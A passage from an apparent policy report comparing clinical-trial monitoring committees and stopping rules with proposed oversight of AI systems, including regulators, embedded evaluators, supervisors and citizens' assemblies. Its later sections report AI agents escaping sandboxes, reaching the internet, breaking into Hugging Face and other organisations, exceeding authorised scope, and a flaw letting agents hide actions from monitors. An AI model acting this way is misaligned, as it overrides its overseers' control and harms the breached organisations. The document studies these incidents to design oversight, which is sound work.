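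On Monday 22 March AstraZeneca announced 79% efficacy. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the company's team had looked at the newer cases, expected them to make almost no difference, and did not warn that the figure might change. That night the board wrote to the company and two government agencies, complaining that the company had released the figure that was "the most favorable for the study" (quoted in Kahn, 2021, *AstraZeneca's U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*). Within hours one of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the board's concern public, and newspapers soon obtained the letter.

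AstraZeneca replied that it had fixed the February cut-off date in advance, and it published the primary analysis two days after the agency's statement. *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021) gives an efficacy of 76% (95% confidence interval 68% to 82%), based on 190 cases, with another 14 still under review. Efficacy would have stayed at roughly 70% even if all 14 had been in vaccinated people, so the dispute was not about whether the vaccine worked.

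Experts disagreed about the board's conduct. Adrian Hill, one of the Oxford scientists who developed the vaccine, called it "extraordinary". The biostatistician David DeMets, who had served on such committees for nearly half a century, said they very rarely challenged press releases. Stephen Evans, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said committees sometimes disagreed with investigators, but usually in private.

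AstraZeneca was right to fix its cut-off date in advance. But by the time of the announcement it knew of another month of cases, and its plan allowed it to warn that the older estimate might fall. One sentence saying so would have dealt with most of the board's complaint. The company was also less trusted than it might have been. Kahn recalls that in November 2020 it had publicized an efficacy of 70.4%, which averaged 62.1% in people who received the planned doses and 90% in a smaller, younger group whose first dose was a half dose.

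The board had no power over the press release, but it could raise the alarm because it also reported to government agencies, one of which was willing to speak publicly. A committee that answered only to the company would have had to choose between keeping quiet and breaking its promise of confidentiality. Going public also did harm, because the dispute gave people another reason to distrust a vaccine that the board's data showed to be effective.

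### Rules and judgement

Most committees treat their boundaries as guidelines. A boundary usually covers one outcome, but members have to consider everything that might happen to a patient, including side effects nobody anticipated when writing the protocol. Stanev gives the example of HIV drugs, which people may take for life. A clear early benefit doesn't show whether the drug will still work years later or become toxic. Members may also learn of results from another trial, or discover that the data are less reliable than they look.

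Stanev compares a stopping rule to a legal rule that can cover too many cases or too few. In *R. v. Salituro* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada considered an old rule, meant to protect marital harmony, that prevented one spouse from testifying against the other for the prosecution. The couple had separated with no prospect of reconciling, so applying the rule would have protected nothing, and the court changed it. A monitoring committee may likewise find that following a boundary would defeat its purpose.

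Stanev gives the example of the Coronary Drug Project, which compared the drug clofibrate with a placebo. During the first 30 months, the difference in deaths crossed the conventional 5% significance level, but the board continued the trial, which ended without showing that clofibrate saved lives. The board met every six months, so it could have checked the data five times in those 30 months. With five checks, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of crossing the 5% level at least once. As in AML12, a stricter boundary might have spared the board from using its discretion.

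A committee that stops a trial for benefit before the results reach the boundary raises the false-positive rate, because it adds successes that the rule would not have allowed. Continuing after the results have crossed the boundary does not raise the rate, provided the trial succeeds only if a later look also crosses it, because every such success would also have counted under the original rule. The AML12 committee used its discretion in this safer direction, continuing the trial after the results had crossed the boundary.

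A regulator could adopt the same restriction for the grid. It could withhold authority from a system that met the criterion, but could not grant authority to one that missed it. This would prevent a developer from persuading the regulator to overlook a failed test, but a nervous regulator could still keep finding reasons to delay a system that was ready. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for each delay would make this harder.

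#### Reasons that nobody can read

Stanev's main complaint is that committees almost never explain publicly why they stopped a trial or let it continue. He accepts the practical grounds for keeping interim data confidential. But without an explanation, patients and other researchers can't judge whether a committee acted properly, and later committees can't learn from its decision.

He proposes that committees work more like courts of appeal. Each decision would state the general principle that justified it, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, and committees would publish their decisions to build up a library of cases. Later committees would normally treat similar cases alike and would have to explain any exceptions. Critics could then challenge the principle itself. He also offers a preliminary model of how committees reach decisions, which could give outsiders a way to assess those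 decisions.

One principle that might be drawn from AML12 is that a committee should not stop a trial for a benefit too large to be medically plausible. Publishing the principle would force people to say when it applies. It is hard to believe that a fifth course of chemotherapy could halve deaths, but the same result might be credible for a completely new kind of drug.

One difficulty with this proposal is that a committee's reasons can alter the trial if they are published while it is running, whereas a judge's reasons don't alter the evidence in the case. If the AML12 committee had announced in 1998 that it was continuing because the benefit looked too good to be true, every doctor in the trial would have known which treatment was ahead. Committees could avoid this by recording their reasons at each meeting and publishing them after the trial. Later committees could then use them, though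 it would be too late to help the trial's participants.

### Whether committees improve decisions

The evidence that monitoring committees lead to better decisions consists mostly of case histories. No study seems to have compared otherwise similar trials with and without a committee. Such a study would be hard to run, since few ethics boards would let investigators monitor a dangerous trial themselves. Stanev, citing work by Eckstein, says there is very little evidence even about how committees reach their interim decisions.

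Case histories are weak evidence because people choose which ones to tell. A committee that doubted a real benefit while patients in the other group died has less reason to publish than one that doubted an early benefit and turned out to be right. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* describes the later results as vindicating the AML12 committee, but the outcome of a decision doesn't show whether it was reasonable. If the fifth course had really halved the death rate, the same reasoning would now look like a fatal mistake.

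A fairer test would compare what each committee recommended with what its stopping boundary alone would have required, across many trials, and use the final results to judge which did better. Researchers could start with trials that continued after crossing a boundary, because those trials collected the data needed to check the decision. They would need to know what each committee saw and why it acted as it did, but committees have mostly kept that information private.

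## Who could adjudicate readiness for AI

Sponsors take a data monitoring committee seriously partly because a regulator can act on its warnings. AI developers face nothing equivalent when they decide how much power to give a system. A readiness criterion also needs an adjudicator, a person or body other than the developer, to judge whether a system meets it. Several organizations already do related work, mostly by testing models or reviewing a company's safety practices. The table shows their status in late 2026.

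| Body | Who appoints and pays it | What it sees | Can it stop anything? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the company supplies its resources | Briefings on safety evaluations, and everything the company's directors see on safety | Yes, it can halt a release | Very little |
| METR, working inside Anthropic | Anthropic chose it; METR is a nonprofit | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | No | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
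| Four assessors inside OpenAI | OpenAI chose them | Selected models, data, code and staff | No | Reports, within agreed limits |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Models that developers agree to share, some before release | No | Selected results |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US testing centre | The US Department of Commerce | Models that developers agree to share, and released models | No | Selected results |
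| Auditor under the White House accord | Unclear | A company's internal safety controls | No, because the accord is voluntary | Unclear |
| California's attorney general, under the state law SB 53 | Voters elect the attorney general, and the state pays | Published safety frameworks, and evidence gathered for court | Can seek fines after a breach | Court filings |

The two government testing bodies are more independent than the evaluators inside the companies because no developer chooses or pays them. But they have access to unreleased models only because developers grant it, so a company that disliked their findings could withdraw it.

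SB 53 has legal force, but the rules it enforces are largely the company's own. A large developer must publish a safety framework and faces penalties for breaking it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI published a new framework in May 2026 to comply with this law and with European rules. It was narrower than the company's existing framework and omitted the commitment to halt further development of a model that reached certain critical capabilities. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking their own commitments, it gives them a reason to commit to less. The state can still sue after something goes wrong. California did so in November 2026, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

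### The committee that can say no

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the only body in the table that can stop a release. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. At first the committee shared its power to delay a launch with the full board.

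The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission as well as shareholders. Delaware's attorney general attached conditions, set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee stays within the nonprofit parent, and its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

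Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data held up other models. He said nobody in the company resisted. Not For Private Gain welcomes this but doubts that the committee can oversee OpenAI properly. In September 2026 every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the group found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its part-time members therefore seem to depend on the company to tell them about risks. The group admits it doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the escapes from test environments that happened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July.

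The committee's best-known power, halting a release, also doesn't cover the decision to give a model authority. A government could give control of its grid to a model that OpenAI had released months earlier for writing software, and the committee would have no new release to halt.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic came closer to keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined confidential details, and METR can publicly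 dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo's task resembles the adjudication of a readiness claim. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains, a team of six will spend four months examining four claims:

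- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim is specific enough for evidence to contradict it, which is a considerable advance on a general assurance that a model is safe.

OpenAI's terms for assessors are more restrictive than its promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI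 replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from these conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo may report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI therefore has a say in which of its employees' statements count as evidence, whereas a clinical trial's sponsor stays out of the monitoring committee's closed session.

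Publication can still have an effect. According to NPR, METR's November report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation. But METR now works inside both companies, which lets it compare them but also means either could damage its work by ending its access.

The White House accord may add another check. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. Thezvi worries that OpenAI is using the accord to replace its earlier, stronger promise of employee-level access, though he hopes the pilot will lead to that access.

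### The panel that would have verified AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have an independent panel of experts check any claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). A great deal of money was at stake in the panel's decision.

The arrangement grew out of an older contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs that contract's history. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two honest judges could disagree for years about whether a system met that description. According to documents that The Information reported in 2024, the companies had privately adopted a definition that was easier to measure, under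 which OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI would declare AGI and the panel would verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) listed the consequences, and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement the following April. The table compares the two agreements.

| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
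|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Last until AGI | Already ended |
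| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Runs through 2032, including models built after AGI | Runs through 2032 |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20%. A verdict one year earlier would therefore have saved OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion of annual revenue. Microsoft would have lost that income, but it would have benefited indirectly from the saving because it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI.

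The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this that the AGI clause is dead, though the April announcement did not mention the panel. The term on research methods might formally remain, but the payments and the exclusive rights no longer depend on the panel's verdict, so the panel has little left to decide.

Even at full strength, the panel would have judged only capability. A system can outperform people at most paid work and still deceive its owners, and one that earns $100 billion may do so by being dangerous in ways customers don't notice. The contract also rewarded OpenAI for a positive verdict, even though such a capable system would be a reason for more caution.

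Microsoft stood to lose from a false declaration, so it had a reason to insist on a fair panel. A readiness decision would probably lack a party with that incentive. When a developer offers to run a country's grid, the government may want the deal as much as the developer does, and the people who would suffer the blackouts have no part in the negotiation. The panel also existed only by contract, so the two companies could remove most of its purpose six months later without asking anyone else.

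### Approval before use

A law can create an adjudicator that companies can't dissolve. Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence of its safety. The FDA regulates drugs this way, as the Federal Aviation Administration does aircraft designs.

Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024) how the FDA acquired its power after a disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside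 the United States, Congress gave the FDA more time, required evidence that drugs worked, and required the agency's approval before a drug could be sold. An expired deadline should likewise count as a refusal when a developer seeks authority for an AI, because otherwise the developer could win by overwhelming a small regulator with paperwork.

Salvador bases his scheme for AI mainly on aircraft certification. The scheme would apply to any model whose planned training exceeded a high threshold of computing power.

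1. Before training, the developer applies for permission, describing the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects to emerge and its security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator writes a list of requirements for legal use, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
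4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document setting out the conditions of use and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The list of requirements serves as a readiness criterion, and the final document could limit a model's authority, for example by allowing it to advise grid engineers but not to operate switches. But the regulator writes the list during training, when it may already know something about how the model performs. A stopping rule would require the main requirements to be written before training starts.

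Salvador identifies several obstacles, including the difficulty of writing a complete list, the lack of reliable experiments, and the possibility that companies will use a model internally without permission. He supports his choice of aviation by citing only two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and his report. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues blame the regulator for letting the manufacturer check much of its own aircraft. An AI regulator short of expertise would be tempted to let developers check much of their own models.

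In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several ways in which FDA-style approval fits AI poorly. A drug is a fixed chemical, whereas developers update AI models and users combine them with other software, so it is hard to define what a regulator has approved. The harms may be too poorly understood for anyone to estimate their probabilities. Risks can also spread from one user or system to another, and different companies may build, adapt and operate the same model. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems, and they don't reject approval regulation outright.

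The first objection has less force against a grant of authority than against approval of a general-purpose model, because the grid criterion applies to one system, one operator and one set of powers, and any change to the system restarts the pilot. The objection about unknown harms has more force, because the irrevocable grant would create conditions that nobody has observed. Approval regulation therefore suits the revocable grant best, since the regulator could withdraw approval if an unforeseen harm appeared.

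### A statutory board and a supervisor with a stop

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers a future in which the US government has taken over the development of AGI. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would vote on the project's safety cases. Because the board could only act on what it knew, the proposal covers at length how bad news would reach it. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously.

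For emergencies, the proposal borrows from CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. OpenAI's committee has no comparable channel that outsiders know of.

The board's weakness is that it would belong to the same government that was building the system. A president who regarded AGI as a race against a foreign power might appoint members who shared that view. Legal authority would protect the board from a company's managers, but not from political pressure to approve the system.

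The supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues is modeled on bank supervisors and could start work without a new law. Banks must pay their supervisor, and the supervisor has a series of powers, ending with the power to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the evaluators promised by the laboratories lack both of these essential features, even with a desk in the building and the right to publish.

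The proposed supervisor would work inside a laboratory, paid from a pool funded by all participating laboratories. It could stop three kinds of action: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The third would cover many grants of authority, including the grid pilot. Before stopping anything, the supervisor would raise its concern with a named senior manager, then the laboratory's board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The laboratory could appeal quickly. In an emergency, the supervisor could impose a short stop that only the independent body could extend.

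The supervisor's decisions not to act would also be recorded, because a supervisor can fail by not using its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recognize that a contract binds only those who sign it. A laboratory that would lose years of work to a stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They suggest that the stop should take effect only once enough laboratories have signed, and that legislation should eventually replace the contract. American banking developed in a similar way, since a New York clearing house examined and expelled its own members before the country had a central bank. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if more decisions are reviewed.

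Another proposal is a separate public body that would judge whether laboratories' accounts of who can stop a system are specific and credible. It would have five to seven members, none from an organization under review. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its funding, so it would need at least five contributors. The body could establish that the grid had a supervisor with a working way to stop the system, but it would not inspect models or certify them as safe, so someone else would have to judge the system itself.

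Approval regulation is the strongest candidate for a permanent arrangement for the grid because it binds every developer and makes refusal the default. A contracted supervisor could start sooner and would learn things a future regulator needs to know.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone

An expert can measure whether the grid system kept blackouts within the draft criterion's margin *M*. Engineering knowledge doesn't determine how large *M* should be, or whether ending power cuts is worth a 1% chance of catastrophe. Unlike a patient offered a drug, nobody can opt out of a national grid, so some institution has to accept the risk for everyone.

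The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give ordinary citizens a much larger role in such decisions. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues for assemblies chosen by lottery from the whole population. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving, whereas elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. Assembly members have no donors to please or re-election to win. They also have time to question experts and one another, which voters in a referendum usually lack. France tried something similar in 2019 and 2020, when 150 randomly chosen people spent months drawing up proposals on climate policy.

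Landemore also argues that such groups can make good decisions. *Democratic Reason* (2013) draws on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a varied group solves a problem better than a group of the best individuals, who may think alike and get stuck in the same place. The argument applies to AI researchers who trained at the same few universities and worked at the same few companies. But it depends on people being able to recognize a better answer when someone shows it to them, and even experts may be unable to recognize the right answer about whether a superintelligent system is hiding its intentions.

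Her case is therefore stronger for setting the acceptable risk than for judging the evidence. Bostrom's analysis showed that the old and sick have more reason than the young and healthy to accept a risky launch. A random assembly would include both groups, and they would have to explain their reasons to one another. A board of technical experts might not include anyone who was seriously ill or lived with daily blackouts.

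A randomly selected assembly is also subject to sampling error. Suppose 47% of a country's people would accept the grid system after hearing the evidence. A random assembly of 150 would have about a 21% chance of producing a majority in favour. Requiring a two-thirds majority would cut that chance of approval to roughly one in a million. But if 60% of the country would accept the system, an assembly under the two-thirds rule would approve it only about 6% of the time. Whoever sets the required majority has to weigh premature approval against undue delay, as a trial designer does.

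The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that asking the public to accept an assembly's result means asking for blind deference, even if the members resemble the public. People outside the assembly did not choose its members, can't remove them and did not take part in their discussions. Elected representatives answer to voters, and legislatures already decide how much risk the public should bear from nuclear plants, medicines and aircraft, usually by setting a general standard and leaving experts to apply it.

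Accountability to voters works less well for the irrevocable grant. Voters control a government mainly by replacing it and reversing what it did, but they could not take the grid back at a later election. A later assembly could not revise an earlier one's judgement either, and future residents would have no vote in either process. If a failure could spread beyond the grid, people in other countries would bear a risk that no national institution had authority to accept for them.

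Dividing the decision between the public and experts would give each the part it has the strongest claim to decide. Leaving it all to experts could guard against the public misunderstanding a technical danger, or accepting it in return for cheaper electricity. But experts have biases too, and many of those who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that sell them. An assembly could recommend the acceptable risk and the size of *M*, the legislature could debate the recommendation and enact the criterion, and an expert regulator would then judge whether the system had met it. None of them could approve a system alone, and a minister could not overrule a failed test.

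### What an AI committee would lack

A monitoring committee for AI could copy the charters and closed meetings of clinical-trial committees within a few months. It would take much longer to reproduce the conditions that make those committees effective, including a regulator that can act on their advice. An AI company that ignores its evaluators risks bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit after the damage is done. Until a regulator can refuse permission based on a committee's advice, the committee's influence will depend largely on the company's goodwill.

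Independent expertise is also scarce. Medical committees can recruit from thousands of doctors and statisticians who have never worked for the sponsor, but the people best able to examine an advanced AI system have often worked for one of a handful of laboratories, or may want to. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that supervisors serve fixed terms, publish their interests and observe a waiting period before joining a laboratory. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool of candidates. Public funding for university researchers and for bodies such as the UK institute would enlarge the pool.

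Reading the evidence may be the hardest problem. A trial committee can read a report of perhaps a hundred pages in an afternoon. During the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need 29 working weeks. After that incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually identified four cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. One person would need about 12 years to read all those records at ten minutes each.

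If each of the four cases appeared in a single record, a committee that read 300 records at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to read about 74,000. A committee looking for rare misconduct therefore needs software to search for it, and the most capable software is likely to be another AI model. If that model comes from the same developer as the one under review, or learned from similar data, it may overlook the misconduct or even conceal it.

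A committee can test its AI reader before relying on it. Members could plant records of known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the reader finds. If it found all 60 planted cases, the committee could use the rule of three to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the reader misses fewer than about 5% of such cases. This estimate applies only to misconduct like the planted examples, which people had to be able to imagine and write. A superintelligent system might do harm in ways that no committee member would recognize, and perhaps only an AI reader could explain them. The committee would then have to decide whether to trust that reader before it could judge whether the system should control the grid.

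## Keeping to the rule when it says no

Suppose the committee finds an AI reader it can trust, and the grid system narrowly misses the pass mark. The developer has spent a year on the pilot, the government has promised cheaper electricity, and an election is four months away. Many of the people who agreed to the pass mark now have a reason to want a lower one.

Precommitment means limiting your own later choices because you expect to be tempted. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and pull the ropes tighter if he begs them to let him go. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the modern example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move past a level chosen while everyone was calm, so that nobody has to choose one during a panic.

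A company is likely to keep to a rule if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A drug company that ignores its stopping rule may lose the regulator's approval, without which it can't sell the drug. AI companies risk much less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that in 11 months Anthropic alone made deals for computing power worth up to $517 billion. A $1 million fine would hardly affect a decision on that scale.

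### The vaccine analysis that Pfizer skipped

In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech planned to check the results of their Covid vaccine trial after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases, with a final analysis at 164. They had to show that the vaccine was more than 30% effective. The vaccine could pass at 32 cases only if no more than 6 of the people who fell ill had received it.

In late October the companies decided to skip the 32-case analysis and start at 62. William Gruber, who led Pfizer's vaccine research, told the news site STAT that they left samples untested in storage while they discussed the change with the FDA. By the time they had tested the samples, there were 94 cases. On 9 November they announced efficacy of more than 90%, which means at most 8 of the 94 had received the vaccine. The final analysis put efficacy at 95%.

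This late change to the trial's plan made success slightly harder. The later thresholds stayed the same, so skipping the look at 32 cases could only remove a chance to pass. For a vaccine with 30% efficacy, that chance was about 0.6%. The companies also didn't know how many of the sick people had received the vaccine, so they couldn't pick a timetable to suit the results.

They handled the announcement less well, because the public learned of the change only when the result came out. President Trump accused Pfizer and the FDA of holding back good news until after the election of 3 November. A vaccine this effective would almost certainly have passed at 32 cases, so an earlier announcement may have been possible. Vaccinations probably wouldn't have started any sooner, because the FDA also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, which the trial didn't have until later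 in November. Publishing the change in October would have removed much of the suspicion, with few drawbacks.

### A drug revived after its trials had stopped

In March 2019 the American company Biogen stopped two identical trials of aducanumab for futility. The drug is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had enrolled 3,285 people with early disease. Biogen's rule was to stop if both trials had less than a 20% chance of success. To predict the remaining results, Biogen pooled data from the two trials, assuming that the drug worked equally well in both. It used only data collected up to 26 December, almost three months before the announcement.

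When Biogen analysed the fuller data, it found that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in EMERGE (p = 0.012), but 2% faster in ENGAGE. Biogen argued that a change to the protocol had allowed more of the EMERGE patients to receive the full dose for long enough, and in October 2019 it announced that it would seek approval after all. The explanation is plausible, but Biogen proposed it after seeing the results. If a drug does nothing, the chance that two such trials both show a significant benefit is about 1 in 1,600, but the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 20.

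In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. After the trials gave conflicting results on the primary endpoint, it accepted a surrogate, reasoning that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. European regulators refused approval, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials. The FDA had required Biogen to run a new trial to confirm the benefit, but in January 2024 the company gave up the drug and ended that trial early. It said its reasons were not related to safety or efficacy.

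Nobody knows whether the futility rule was wrong about aducanumab. A similar antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a later trial, which makes a small benefit from aducanumab more plausible. But stopping the trials ended the best chance of finding out, because many patients came off the drug before completing treatment. Biogen could have reduced the risk of stopping by mistake if it had first repeated the futility calculation with the latest data, and for each trial separately. Once the trials had stopped, only a new one could have settled the question, and the FDA should have required it before approval.

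Wrongly rejecting the system for the grid would matter less than wrongly rejecting an effective Alzheimer's treatment. The developer could enter the system in another pilot, but patients can't recover what they lose while they go without the treatment.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

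The policy had some effect while compliance was manageable. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It said the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at higher levels. For example, the research organization RAND reported that security against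 the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

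The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. From the second version of the policy, an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". One critic, commenting on his post, replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly said so more than a dozen times, and argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

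Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it would have had to fall behind its rivals or use the escape clause, and using the clause would have given it a reason to understate the extra risk from its own models. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. This defends the company's candour well, but it also supports the critic's argument. If well-informed observers never expected Anthropic to keep the pledge, it can't have restrained the company much.

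Anthropic at least published its reasons, and it changed the rule before reaching the higher levels where compliance might have been impossible. But unlike Pfizer, it loosened the rule, did not need a regulator's agreement, and already knew that some of its models were close to the thresholds.

### What stopped OpenAI

OpenAI has paused its work several times, mostly after something went wrong. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

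The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training on 1 October. Outsiders could not fully confirm the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

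OpenAI also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Press reports said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites Astra as an example of the models the company holds back when more time is needed to meet its safety standards.

| Decision | What produced it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards, May 2025 | A written rule, applied cautiously because the tests were ambiguous |
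| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | The company's judgement that the rule had become unworkable |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | An incident, followed by a judgement |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | An incident, followed by a judgement |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests and a judgement; it is unclear whether a preset threshold decided it |

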